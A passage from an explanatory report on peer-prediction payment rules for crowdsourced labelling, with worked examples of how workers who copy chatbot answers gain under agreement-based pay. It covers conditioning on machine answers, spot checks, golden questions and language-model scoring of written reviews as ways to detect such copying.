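If yes and no are equally likely to be correct and two honest workers are each right 80% of the time, their average payment is 0.13. Averaging over the orders reduces the standard deviation from 1.12 to 0.84, which is still more than six times the average payment. If the requester scored the questions four at a time, it would need about 170 rounds, or 680 questions, before the workers' average payment was two standard errors above zero. If it scored them all as one batch, it would need roughly 110 questions.

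Aznag and colleagues reduce the number of questions a little further by stopping early. If the first three questions all produce the same pair of answers, the payment will be zero whatever happens on the fourth, so the requester needn't ask it. The requester can then run a five-question version a quarter of the time, which makes payments less variable while keeping the average at four questions or fewer.

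They also describe rules that work with any number of possible answers by letting the number of questions vary. These rules can reward relations between answers that the determinant does not detect. One needs only three questions on average, but its payment grows with the number of questions, so a worker can earn more by avoiding the answer that would end the session.

The guarantees described so far concern average pay, but a worker who dislikes risk may also care about how much pay varies. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for rules that give honest workers a better distribution of scores as well as a better average. It concentrates on agreement rules because their scores are averages of many simple scores, such as 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

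### When people know more than they can report

A pharmacist who says "unsafe" may be nearly certain or only slightly worried. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that having more possible impressions than answers undermines guarantees that hold when people have only two possible impressions.

In their main example, each worker's impression of an essay's quality is the sum of the essay's true quality and a personal error, both drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The requester asks workers to say "high" whenever their impression is above 0.1, so a worker whose impression is 0.11 should say "high". But half of her impression is probably error, so she expects a colleague's to be nearer the average, with only a 48% chance of being above 0.1. Under output agreement, she does better to say "low".

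If people just above the threshold say "low", the effective threshold rises, for example to 0.13. People just above the new threshold then have the same reason to switch, and this continues until everyone says "low" about everything. A threshold that starts slightly below zero falls instead, until everyone says "high".

Subtracting chance agreement stops this collapse. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the threshold in this example moves to 0 wherever it starts, and workers' reports stay informative. But workers will call half the essays high, even if the teacher wanted to reserve that grade for the best tenth. Kong's determinant rule and the small-group version of Prelec's rule have the same threshold.

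Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for finer grades than the requester needs. If there are four grades and correlated agreement also counts neighbouring grades as matches, the thresholds settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The requester can then use any of these three as its line between high and low, but no others, because the workers' incentives determine where the thresholds settle.

### Why a shared model makes coordination easy

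Subtracting chance agreement works against people who always write "safe", because that answer is the same for every question. It doesn't work if people coordinate on something that varies between questions. Graders could, for example, mark an essay high if its first word begins with a letter from A to M. Two graders who did this would always agree on the same essay and agree only by chance on different ones, so they would earn more than honest graders who sometimes disagree. Before chatbots, strangers would have struggled to settle on such a trick without talking to each other, and its answers would have been useless to anyone honest.

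A chatbot's answers also change with the question, but people who copy them don't have to coordinate, because each pastes in the question and gets nearly the same reply. The reply is often right, so even someone whose colleagues are all honest loses little by copying it.

Suppose a requester asks yes-or-no questions for which yes and no are equally likely to be correct. Honest workers are right 80% of the time, independently of one another. The model's usual answer is also right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the workers'. Because the model's answers vary a little between sessions, each copied answer matches the usual one 95% of the time. A copied answer is therefore right 77% of the time, slightly less often than an honest one.

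Two honest workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 64% + 4% = 68% of questions. Answers to different questions match half the time, and correlated agreement subtracts that rate, so it pays 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. A copyist agrees with an honest worker on 66.2% of questions and earns 0.162. Two copyists agree when both get the usual answer or both miss it, which happens on 90.5% of questions and pays 0.405.

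| Pair | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Determinant rule, scaled to a maximum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Copyist and honest worker (each earns) | 0.662 | 0.162 | 0.105 |
| Two copyists | 0.905 | 0.405 | 0.656 |
| Two people who always say yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Now let *c* be the share of other workers who copy. Under correlated agreement, an honest worker expects

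0.18 − 0.018*c*,

and a copyist expects

0.162 + 0.243*c*.

Copying and honest work pay the same at *c* = 0.069, so copying pays more once more than about 7% of the others copy. If half of them copy, a copyist earns 0.284 and an honest worker earns 0.171.

This ignores the effort of doing the work. At $100 a point, honest work among honest colleagues pays $18 and copying pays $16.20. If answering a question properly takes more than $1.80 worth of effort, copying is better even for the first person to try it. Raising the pay makes honesty more attractive only while fewer than 7% of the others copy, and above that share it makes copying more attractive.

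The determinant rule is even easier to exploit, although it has the strongest guarantee. With two equally likely answers, it pays in proportion to the square of what correlated agreement pays. Two copyists earn 2.25 times as much as two honest workers under correlated agreement, and five times as much under the determinant rule. Copying pays more than honesty once about 4% of the others copy.

This doesn't contradict Kong's theorem, which compares honesty with other things a worker could do with her own signal. The proof assumes that workers don't communicate, so only her signal connects her report to anyone else's. A copyist drops his own signal and submits one that other copyists share, so the model connects their reports even if they have never communicated. Kong's method for ranking workers fails for the same reason. If half the workers copy, it ranks the copyists first, even though their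 answers are right less often.

How many others must copy before copying pays more than honest work depends on how accurate honest workers are compared with the model. If honest workers are right 90% of the time and nothing else changes, copying pays more only once about 35% of the others copy. If the model's usual answer is right 90% of the time and honest workers stay at 80%, a lone copyist earns 0.216 while the honest workers earn 0.18. Each worker then gains by copying from the start, even if honest work takes no effort. A requester who uses correlated agreement with workers less accurate than the model therefore pays them to copy it.

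Prelec's rule handles copying somewhat better, because an answer that is exactly as common as predicted scores zero. If all workers submit the same machine answer and predict that the others will too, each gets ln(1) = 0. But copyists might also paste in a chatbot's guess that 68% of honest workers would agree with its answer. If 95% then give that answer, it is more common than predicted and scores 0.33. The inaccurate predictions lower the second part of their score, so their total depends on how much weight that part has.

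Under correlated agreement, copyists would lose most of their advantage if the requester compared only questions to which the machine gives the same answer, as in the earlier comparison of specialists and copyists.

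## Scoring only what the machine's answer does not contain

When the requester compares only questions to which the chatbot gave the same answer, any agreement between workers beyond chance must come from something other than the chatbot's answer, such as the workers' own knowledge.

### Paying for what less effort would miss

Kong and Schoenebeck proposed this idea in 2018, before today's chatbots, with a focus on graders who check an essay's grammar but skip its argument. They assume that people who know more or work harder also know what less informed people will say. For example, someone who knows that Maine is the state closest to Africa usually knows that most people will say Florida. Similarly, a grader who has followed an essay's argument has also noticed its grammar.

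In their worked example, graders can judge an essay's length, its writing or its quality. Writing takes more effort to judge than length, and quality takes the most. A grader who makes a harder judgement also learns the results of the easier ones. Graders recognise good writing 90% of the time but good quality only 70% of the time, and most good essays are also well written. If the requester pays for everything a grader's report reveals about a colleague's report, a grader who stops at the writing earns 99% as much as one who also judges the quality. If the requester pays only for what the report reveals about the colleague's quality grade once the length and writing are known, the grader who judges the quality earns 2.8 times as much as the one who stops at the writing.

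That extra information is scarce, so the requester has to pay a lot for it. Suppose two of the ten graders can judge quality with 5 units of effort, while the other eight need 10. Kong and Schoenebeck calculate that the cheapest workable scheme pays 424 per unit of information about quality and only 0.56 per unit about writing. The two efficient graders then earn 5 each, which just covers their effort, and the best choice for the other eight is to do nothing.

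When there are many essays, the requester can reward two graders for agreeing about the quality of the same essay and subtract their agreement across different essays with the same length and writing. When there is only one question, the requester also asks each person to predict what less informed people will say, and pays for accurate predictions. An expert can then answer Maine and still earn something for predicting that others will say Florida.

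Kong and Schoenebeck suggested getting the low-effort judgments from machine learning or from graders who get only 15 seconds per essay. A chatbot is now the obvious choice, but it doesn't fit their hierarchy, because it draws on information a specialist lacks and a specialist can't always predict what it will say. They also warned that the scheme may fail if less informed people agree to report something irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word. They left tests with real graders to future work.

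### Grouping questions by the machine's answer

Zhang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, dropped the hierarchy. Their rule, conditioned correlated agreement, requires only that the requester can get machine answers to the same questions. It works as follows:

1. The requester puts each question to a model and groups the questions by the model's answer.
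2. For each question a worker answered, the requester picks a random colleague who also answered it. The worker gains 1 if the two answers agree.
3. The requester picks another question from the same group that this colleague answered. The worker loses 1 if her answer to the first question agrees with the colleague's answer to the second.
4. The requester averages the results within each group, then combines the groups in proportion to their size.

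The expected score is

Σ P(Z = z) × [P(agree on the same question | z) − P(agree on different questions | z)],

where the sum runs over the possible machine answers z. With more than two possible answers, the requester has to work out separately for each group which pairs count as agreement. On a five-point scale, that means estimating 25 pairs in each of five groups, which takes a lot of data.

The machine said yes to all 100 questions. Under this rule, the two specialists who answered them would earn 0.135 each, and the two copyists would earn nothing.

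### What copying pays now

In practice, copied answers vary a little, so workers who copy usually keep some of their advantage. In the earlier example, honest workers and the model's usual answer are each right 80% of the time, and each copied answer matches the usual one 95% of the time. The requester's own sample of the model varies in the same way.

When the requester's sample is yes, the correct answer is yes 77% of the time, and an honest worker answers yes 66.2% of the time. Two people who answered yes that often without looking at the questions would agree on 55.2% of them. Two honest workers agree on 68%, so they earn the difference, 0.128. The table applies the same calculation to the other pairs.

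| Pair | Agree on the same question | Agree on different questions in the group | Conditioned score | Ordinary correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 68.0% | 55.2% | 0.128 | 0.18 |
| Copyist and honest worker | 66.2% | 63.1% | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Two copyists | 90.5% | 82.8% | 0.077 | 0.405 |

Grouping the questions lowers the scores of honest pairs by 29% and those of pairs with at least one copyist by 81%. If a share *c* of the other workers copy, an honest worker's expected score is now 0.128 − 0.097*c* and a copyist's is 0.031 + 0.046*c*. Copying gives the higher expected score only when more than about 68% of the others copy, compared with 7% under the ordinary rule.

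This rule also makes honest work worthwhile on questions that take more effort. At $100 a point, a worker whose colleagues are honest earns $12.75 by working honestly and $3.08 by copying. Honest work is therefore worthwhile if answering a question takes less than $9.67 worth of effort, compared with $1.80 under the ordinary rule. But universal copying remains an equilibrium, because a worker whose colleagues all copy earns $7.70 by copying and only $3.08 by working honestly.

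The copyists' remaining score comes from questions on which the requester's sample differed from the model's usual answer. The requester can reduce this score by asking the model each question three times and grouping questions by the majority answer, which matches its usual answer 99.3% of the time. Two copyists then score 0.012, while two honest workers still score 0.117, and copying scores higher than honest work only once 94% of the other workers copy.

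Individual scores remain noisy. With a single machine sample, an honest worker's score on one question has a standard deviation of 0.66, five times its average. She would have to answer about 185 questions before her average was two standard errors above a lone copyist's expected score. If the requester compares each answer with many other questions in the group instead of one, about 90 answers are enough.

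### When the worker copied a different model

So far, the requester has sampled the same model that the workers copied, but it usually can't know which model that was. The next table shows what happens if the requester samples another model that is also right 80% of the time. In the second row, the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli found among nine models. In the third row, their errors are unrelated.

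| What the requester samples | Two honest workers | Copyist and honest worker | Two copyists | Copying pays more once this share copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model the workers copied | 0.128 | 0.031 | 0.077 | 68% |
| Another model with related errors | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.283 | 18% |
| Another model with unrelated errors | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.362 | 5% |
| None (ordinary correlated agreement) | 0.18 | 0.162 | 0.405 | 7% |

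Sampling a model unrelated to the one the copyists used is slightly worse than sampling none. Honest workers lose as much of their score as before, because any accurate machine answer contains some of what they know, but the copyists keep most of theirs. Real models overlap, which makes a second model a weak check on the first but helps the requester here, because sampling one model also lowers the scores of workers who copied from another.

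Zhang and colleagues suggest that a requester who doesn't know which model workers use should sample several, score each worker against each one, and keep the worker's lowest score. An honest worker should score reasonably well against any of the models, while a copyist should score badly against the one he copied. In a simulation where copyists chose at random between two models and the requester sampled both, this was the most reliable of the methods they compared. It doesn't help when workers copy from a model the requester didn't sample, and because the scores are noisy, an honest worker's lowest score will sometimes be bad by chance.

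Zhang and colleagues worry less about copyists who each use a different model, because their answers would have less in common and ordinary methods could flag them as outliers. That is less reassuring if different models make many of the same mistakes, as Kohli's models did.

### What the theorems cover

Zhang and colleagues prove one guarantee that covers every form of cheating and another that covers only simple copying and guessing.

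The broader guarantee has two conditions. Once the requester has its own machine sample, a worker's copy must say almost nothing more about the truth. And once the truth is known as well, two workers' copies must be almost unrelated to each other. Let εᵢ and εⱼ be the largest departures from the first condition for two workers, let ε be the largest departure from the second, and let *k* be the number of possible answers. Then no form of cheating can earn a worker more than

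k²(ε + εᵢ + εⱼ) + k³(εᵢ + εⱼ)

above what she would earn if everyone were honest.

This bound is small only if the requester's sample is an almost perfect substitute for the workers' copies. If all three departures are 0.01, the bound is 0.28 for yes-or-no questions, more than twice what two honest workers score in the example. For a five-point scale it is 3.25, although no score can exceed 1. In the running example, εᵢ and εⱼ are already 0.026, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee there.

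Zhang and colleagues also argue that these conditions can't simply be dropped, using a case in which two workers earn more by merging their own answers with copied ones than by being honest. In their example, a worker's own signal depends on her copied answer even when the truth is known, which their model rules out. But a simpler case that fits the model leads to the same conclusion.

Suppose the requester's model has marked a group of comments as harmless, but 30% of them are toxic and the workers always recognise which. The workers can also consult a second model, which flags 25% of the comments for reasons unrelated to whether they are toxic. It gives both workers the same answers. Whether the two workers report honestly, copy the second model or merge the two, they always agree on the same comment. Their scores therefore depend only on how often they would agree across different comments:

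- If both are honest, they would agree 58% of the time and earn 0.42.
- If both copy the second model, they would agree 62.5% of the time and earn 0.375.
- If both write "toxic" whenever either they or the model think so, they would agree 50.1% of the time and earn 0.499.

Merging earns workers the most, although it mislabels 17.5% of the comments. A worker who merged alone would earn only 0.315, so both workers would have to coordinate on the same merging strategy.

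The narrower guarantee covers workers who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest. It requires only that two honest workers score higher than two copyists, and higher than a copyist paired with an honest worker. The running example meets this condition, since 0.128 is more than both 0.077 and 0.031. Everyone then earns more if all are honest than if some copy or guess. The guarantee doesn't make honesty the best choice for someone whose colleagues mostly copy, so copying still earns more when over 68% of them do. It also doesn't protect against merging, because the group of toxic comments meets the condition too.

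### Workers who think first and then ask the machine

Workers can blend the two sources without intending to cheat. Suppose a worker is sure of her answer on half the questions and right on 95% of those. On the other half, she only leans toward an answer and is right 65% of the time. If she reports her own view throughout, she is right 80% of the time, like the honest workers in the example. If she uses the chatbot's answer whenever she is unsure, she is right 77% of the time on those questions and 86% overall.

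Blending improves her answers but lowers her pay. When her colleagues report their own views, she earns 0.128 by reporting hers and 0.111 by blending. To the requester, her score looks like that of an honest worker who is right only 76% of the time.

Her pay falls because the rule rewards an answer for being more common among her colleagues than it usually is in that group. Suppose the machine says yes and she leans towards no. Yes is still more likely to be correct, at 64%. But her leaning raises the chance that a colleague will say no from 34% to 41%, so "no" earns her more. The requester should therefore combine the workers' answers with the machine's rather than treat them as final. A worker who has already combined the two has removed some of what the requester was paying for.

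Blending can also sustain itself once it is common. In this example, a worker earns more by blending once about 85% of her colleagues do. If all of them blend, she earns 0.114 by blending and 0.111 by reporting her own view. Everyone then earns less than if all had reported their own views.

Asking the worker to answer before she sees the machine's answer would keep the two separate, but the payment rule can't establish whether she did so. Zhang and colleagues conclude that catching people who have their own view but cheat anyway may require checking many answers against the truth. They leave open how to distinguish harmful copying from useful collaboration with a model.

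### Tests with simulated copyists

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of human judgments. In the first, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. Five people judged each comment, and each worker judged 73 on average. In the second, people recruited through Prolific compared two chatbot answers at a time, rating on a five-point scale which was better. They made 10,461 comparisons, an average of about 180 each.

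The copied answers came from five models dating from 2022 to 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Mistral and Phi. Each model answered every question three times, so that one answer could serve as the requester's sample and the other two as copies.

The conditions for the broader guarantee did not hold. After conditioning on a sample from the same model, a copy usually still had something in common with human answers and with other copies. In the preference comparisons, the measure of what two copies had in common, which is twice the score the rule gives, ranged from 0.055 to 0.256, compared with about 0.05 for random answers. For the hatefulness labels, the measure was close to zero for some pairs of models.

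The weaker condition did much better. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of copies with pairs of human labellers 100 times, always conditioning on the model that had produced one of the copies, and the human pair had more in common 99 times. In the exception, two GPT-4 copies of the preference ratings scored 0.256 and two people scored 0.225. GPT-3.5 on toxicity was also very close, at 0.161 for the copies and 0.167 for the people. When the requester's sample came from a different model, copies often kept much more of what they shared with human answers.

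To test whether the rule could find copyists, Zhang and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the labellers with simulated ones who copied a model throughout, up to another 20% with others who guessed at random, and up to 20% more with others who nearly always gave the most common label. They measured how often a randomly chosen original labeller scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater. This figure, the AUC, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for a method no better than chance.

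The next table gives the average AUC on the preference data. It includes a standard method by Dawid and Skene, which estimates the correct answers and each worker's error rates together, without using machine answers.

| Model copied | Ordinary correlated agreement | Dawid and Skene's method | Conditioned correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
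| Mistral | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Conditioning made the most difference for GPT-4, the strongest of the five models. Before conditioning, GPT-4's ratings had more in common with a human labeller's than two experts' ratings had with each other, so workers who copied it looked excellent. The weaker models gave more unusual answers, and Dawid and Skene's method, without a machine sample, caught their copyists at least as well as conditioning did. The difference was larger in the worst tenth of the GPT-4 simulations, where the AUC was 0.77 or less with conditioning and 0.43 or less without it.

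The rule did well even on the one combination for which the weaker condition failed. This is possible because that condition compares a crowd made up entirely of copyists with one made up entirely of honest workers. In the simulations, at most a fifth of the labellers copied GPT-4, so a copyist was usually paired with someone who had not.

On the comment labels, conditioning raised the AUC for people who copied GPT-4 by only 0.01 to 0.02 over the ordinary rule. It usually helped more for the other four models. For example, it raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.85 for people who copied Gemma's toxicity labels. The requester could beat the ordinary rule in every case but one with machine answers to a sample of half the questions, and a fifth was sometimes enough.

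An AUC of 0.85 means that a cheater outscores an original labeller in 15% of pairs. The score is useful for deciding whose work to check, but it is a weak basis for refusing to pay someone. The true AUC could be higher, because some of the original labellers may have been cheating themselves. It could also be lower, because the simulated cheaters never edited an answer, switched models halfway through or thought about a question first, as real ones might.

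### Newer models

The weaker condition depends on people having something in common that the machine lacks, which may change as models improve. Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that this varies by task. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), recent models were still poor substitutes for people in judging whether online comments are toxic. Their agreement with the reference labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.10 to 0.33, while a single human rater reached 0.43.

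In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), by contrast, models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, on both easy and difficult tasks. Crowd workers agreed with the coders less. A requester who scored such a task by plain agreement would therefore rank workers who copied a model's answers above honest crowd workers. Neither study grouped questions by a machine's answer, so neither shows whether the human coders still shared information that the models lacked. A requester can find out by running Zhang and colleagues' comparison on a small batch of answers from people it has watched at work.

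People sometimes share a mistaken belief that the machine lacks. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people, the rule could reward the wrong kind of agreement. Suppose the correct answer to a geography question is Maine, but many people believe it is Florida. If a chatbot answers correctly, the people who say Florida agree with one another because of a belief that the machine's answer doesn't contain, and the rule can reward them for it. The rule is safest where human judgment itself defines the correct answer, as with preferences, or where the requester has other evidence that its experts have knowledge the machine lacks.

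### Written answers

Two written reviews of the same scientific paper almost never match word for word, so a requester can't count agreements. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) use a language model's predictions instead. Given one reviewer's report, the model calculates how probable a second reviewer's report is, word by word. The first reviewer's score is the logarithm of that probability, so she earns more if her report helps to predict the second reviewer's. They call this the generative peer prediction mechanism.

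Reviews of the same paper also have shallow similarities, such as a shared topic and shared terms. A second version, the generative synopsis peer prediction mechanism, also gives the model the paper's abstract before it predicts. A review that merely restates the abstract then adds little to the prediction. In both versions, another model first rewrites each review as a list of points in a standard style, so that similar phrasing doesn't raise the score.

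Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the model's probabilities are close enough to the true ones, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. They tested the first version on Yelp restaurant reviews and both versions on reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference. The ICLR reviews were from 2020, before reviewers could easily have used a chatbot. Replacing a review with one of a different paper or restaurant clearly lowered the score. Deleting every other sentence also clearly lowered the scores of ICLR reviews, but the effect on the much shorter Yelp reviews was barely detectable.

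The abstract helps the score separate human reviews from machine-written ones. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score by 2.9 points without the abstract and by 5.4 with it. The change varied greatly from paper to paper, with standard deviations of 20.5 and 14.7 respectively. A requester could measure this difference for a particular reviewer by generating its own review of each paper and scoring both reviews against the same colleague's. At these averages, the reviewer would be two standard errors ahead after about 200 papers without the abstract or 30 with it, and few people review even 30 papers for one conference.

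Zhang and colleagues removed what a whole machine-written review contains, not only what the abstract contains. GPT-4 scored each review on 19 topics, such as novelty and clarity, giving 1 for praise, −1 for criticism and 0 if the review didn't mention the topic. The researchers then subtracted the part of each reviewer's scores that was proportional to the machine review's scores and measured how similar the remainders were. On reviews of 500 ICLR papers from 2024, this picked out simulated copyists better than comparing the full sets of scores. They offer the method as a rule of thumb, since their theorems don't cover it, and note that human reviews are very noisy.

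*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) turned the generative mechanisms into a quality measure called GEM. It calculates how much more probable a colleague's review becomes once the model has read the review under test. GEM-S does the same, but the model reads the abstract first. On about 180 student reviews of project proposals, GEM-S had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the instructor's grades, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o as a judge.

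The GPT-4o judge was much easier to fool than GEM. Xu and colleagues had a model write reviews of papers after seeing only their abstracts. GPT-4o graded these 0.7 standard deviations higher than reviews by people who had been asked to read the papers, while GEM-S scored them 0.6 lower. Rephrasing a review or padding it with empty sentences also raised GPT-4o's grades but not the GEM scores. The newer judges tested in *Scoring Rules!* (2026) were still vulnerable to padding. Others have since applied GEM's approach to models' own answers, as in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026).

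Whether humans or models score higher also depends on what the requester removes. Xu and colleagues used GEM to compare models with human reviewers at ICLR 2023. Several large models beat the average human reviewer, even when the score excluded information in the abstract. When it also excluded the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviewers scored highest. Xu and colleagues suggest that large models are good at finding and repeating such statements, while people often leave them out to save time. The models in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may now match human reviewers on criticism too.

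All of these methods still need some reviews that people wrote themselves. Xu and colleagues point out that their measure could give GPT-4o the highest score if every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o.

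## Adding known-answer questions and repeated questions

Payment by agreement fails if everyone submits the same model's answers. A requester can guard against this by paying for correct answers to a small share of the questions. In a spot check, a trusted specialist answers a random sample of the questions, and the requester compares the workers' answers with the specialist's. A known-answer question, or golden question, is one the requester mixes into the work already knowing the correct answer. Every spot check takes some of the specialist's time, but the requester can reuse a known-answer question many times.

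### Why adding peer prediction can require more checks

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) asked how many spot checks it takes to make honest work worthwhile, and whether using peer prediction on the unchecked questions lowers that number. In their model, a grader can make the effort to read an essay and learn its quality, or effortlessly glance at something like its length. Everyone who glances notices the same thing, which is unrelated to quality.

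They first show that peer prediction can't solve this problem alone. A rule based only on the graders' reports can't distinguish reading from glancing. If it pays more for one pattern of agreement than for another, glancing may happen to produce the better-paid pattern. Conditioned correlated agreement avoids this problem because the requester has its own copy of the signal that graders get from glancing.

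Suppose half the essays are good, and a grader who reads them is right 80% of the time. Reading takes $3 worth of effort per essay. Graders could instead go by an essay's first letter. For each checked essay, the requester pays the grader $100 if their grade matches the trusted grade, and subtracts $100 if their grade on a second essay matches the trusted grade on a third. On average, a grader who reads earns $30 per checked essay, and one who goes by the first letter earns nothing. If the requester pays a fixed amount for unchecked essays, it needs to check only 10% of the essays to make reading worthwhile.

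Now suppose the requester uses correlated agreement on the unchecked essays. Graders who read them earn $18, but graders who all use the trick earn $50. The requester has to check more than 56% of the essays before everyone earns more by reading than by using the trick, and more than 66% before one grader gains by abandoning the trick while the others keep using it. Under peer prediction, the requester has to make effort worthwhile for each grader and also make it pay more than the group can earn by coordinating. Fixed pay avoids the second requirement because a grader's income doesn't depend on her colleagues.

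Gao and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If coordinating on the low-effort signal is an equilibrium that pays everyone more than honesty when honest answers take no effort and nobody checks, then adding peer prediction never reduces the share of questions that need checking. Under mild conditions, every rule they knew of that works without prior knowledge of the graders' accuracy had this weakness. Checking with fixed pay had also worked in a peer grading system that the same researchers studied over three years of a large class.

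Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute how much this proves. They point out that the theorem holds the payment for a checked answer fixed. If the requester multiplied that payment by ten, it could check 1% of the essays instead of 10%. They also object that the theorem assumes the low-effort signal pays better, which almost guarantees its conclusion.

In their own simulation, 50 workers each answered 50 questions, and the requester ranked them and paid by rank. At a moderate level of effort, correlated agreement motivated workers nearly as well as checking half of all answers against the truth, and plain output agreement did better than checking 60%. But the simulated workers who made no effort guessed independently, so they had no signal they could agree on without effort. Xu and colleagues accept that such signals are common and that these signals make the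 2016 result a potentially strong criticism. People who compare chatbot answers, for example, can more easily agree on which one sounds authoritative than on which one is true.

### Spot checks when the cheap signal is a chatbot

Spot checks are less effective against chatbot use than against a shortcut like grading an essay by its first letter, because a chatbot's answer is often correct. Gao and colleagues assume that a worker who knows she will be checked prefers to make the effort. If the chatbot is as accurate as she is, that assumption fails, because she would pass the check just as often by copying its answers.

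In the running example, honest workers are right 80% of the time and copied answers 77%. A checked question pays $30 for honest work and $27 for copying. If honest work takes $2 worth of effort, the requester has to check 67% of the questions. If it takes more than $3, even checking every question isn't enough.

The requester can do much better by grouping the checked questions by the machine's answer, as Zhang and colleagues do with agreement between workers. The requester pays for a match with the trusted answer, and subtracts the payment if the worker's answer matches the trusted answer to another question in the same group. An honest worker now earns $21.25 per checked question and a copyist earns $5.13. The gap grows from $3 to about $16, so checking 12% of the questions is enough.

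The table shows what share of the questions the requester has to check before universal copying stops being an equilibrium.

| Pay on unchecked questions | Plain checks | Checks grouped by the machine's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 67% | 12% |
| Correlated agreement | 96% | 65% |
| Conditioned correlated agreement | 87% | 32% |

Fixed pay needs the fewest checks in both columns, even though the theorem no longer fully applies to the conditioned rule. Under that rule, the group already earns more by being honest, even without checks: $10.75 per worker per question after effort if everyone is honest, against $7.70 if everyone copies. But a worker whose colleagues all copy still loses by being honest, and checks have to make up that loss. A requester that expects mostly honest workers can rely on the conditioned rule and check very little. If it fears that most workers already copy,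 it does better to pay a fixed amount for unchecked answers and spend its money on grouped checks.

### What workers do when they know about the test

Many companies pay a bonus to workers who do well on known-answer questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model this as a game between a company and a worker. The company announces a base wage, a bonus and a pass mark. The worker then decides how careful to be, which the company can't see. The company estimates her care from her answers to *n* golden questions and pays the bonus if the estimate reaches the pass mark.

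If a worker's care were fixed, the chance of misjudging her would fall exponentially with the number of questions, *n*. A 10% chance with 25 questions would be 0.01% with 100. But with more questions, a careful worker is almost certain to pass, so she can take a little less care and still expect the bonus. She keeps relaxing until she is only just above the pass mark, where luck still affects whether she passes.

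The company can raise the pass mark to keep the worker at the level of care it wants, but she then risks missing the bonus through bad luck and wants compensation for that risk. Liu and colleagues prove that even with the best pass mark, the company's loss from not seeing her care directly shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 therefore removes about 58% of the loss. These results assume that the worker dislikes risk. If she cared only about average pay and the company could set the payments freely, a single question would be enough.

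They draw two criteria for golden questions from the model. First, a golden question's answer must be certain, because if careful people split evenly on it, a thoughtful answer can't be distinguished from a random guess. Second, the question should look like the ordinary ones and come from the same source. Otherwise workers can spot the golden questions and take care only on those. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few dozen to a hundred, since workers can learn to recognise a small set.

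To find suitable questions, they used a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. They selected the comparisons it predicted with the highest confidence. On most of the six datasets they tried, the top tenth of predictions by confidence matched the recorded preferences over 90% of the time.

They then recruited 90 people on the platform Prolific to choose the safer of two chatbot answers in nine comparisons, two of which were golden. For half of the people, the golden questions looked like all the others. For the other half, the same questions contained an instruction to pick a particular answer, like the attention checks common in surveys. People who passed both golden questions earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

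With the ordinary-looking questions, people who passed chose the expected answer in 92.2% of the other seven comparisons, and people who failed did so in 81.1%. With the instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking questions therefore separated careful from careless workers by 11 points instead of 7, but with only 45 people in each half, that four-point difference could easily be chance.

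### Choosing questions that models get wrong

The reward model was more than 99.99% certain about both golden questions in that experiment. Questions that easy for one model are probably easy for a chatbot too, so a copyist would likely pass. Simple checks can even favour copyists over honest workers. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) included a check that was meant to be easy to spot, but only 24% of crowdworkers passed it, while two language models passed.

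Machine answers are easy to get, so a third criterion is therefore that models tend to get the known-answer question wrong. Otherwise, the question can't separate experts from people who copy a model's answers. Suppose a requester asks ten such questions and requires at least seven correct answers. An expert who is right 90% of the time has a 98.7% chance of passing. A copyist's chance depends on how often their model is right on these particular questions.

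| Chance of being right on each question | Passes with at least 7 of 10 | Passes with at least 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 17% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 38% | 4.6% |
| 70% | 65% | 15% |
| 80% | 88% | 38% |
| 90% (the expert) | 98.7% | 74% |

If four experts and six copyists take the test, almost everyone who passes is an expert when the model is right 30% of the time, but 57% of those who pass are copyists when it is right 80% of the time. In the second case, raising the pass mark to nine would still admit 38% of the copyists and would turn away a quarter of the experts.

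Asking more questions helps, but slowly. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 86, the expert passes 93% of the time and a copyist whose model is right 80% of the time passes 8% of the time. Ten questions that the model gets right 30% of the time distinguish the two better than those 100 do. One correct answer to such a question triples the odds that the worker is an expert, as do about nine correct answers to the questions that are easier for the model.

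This criterion conflicts with the first one, because models often fail on questions whose answers are uncertain. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) found 15 exam questions that all 60 models it tested got wrong. Most asked for the "best possible" or most appropriate answer, and experts might disagree about some of them.

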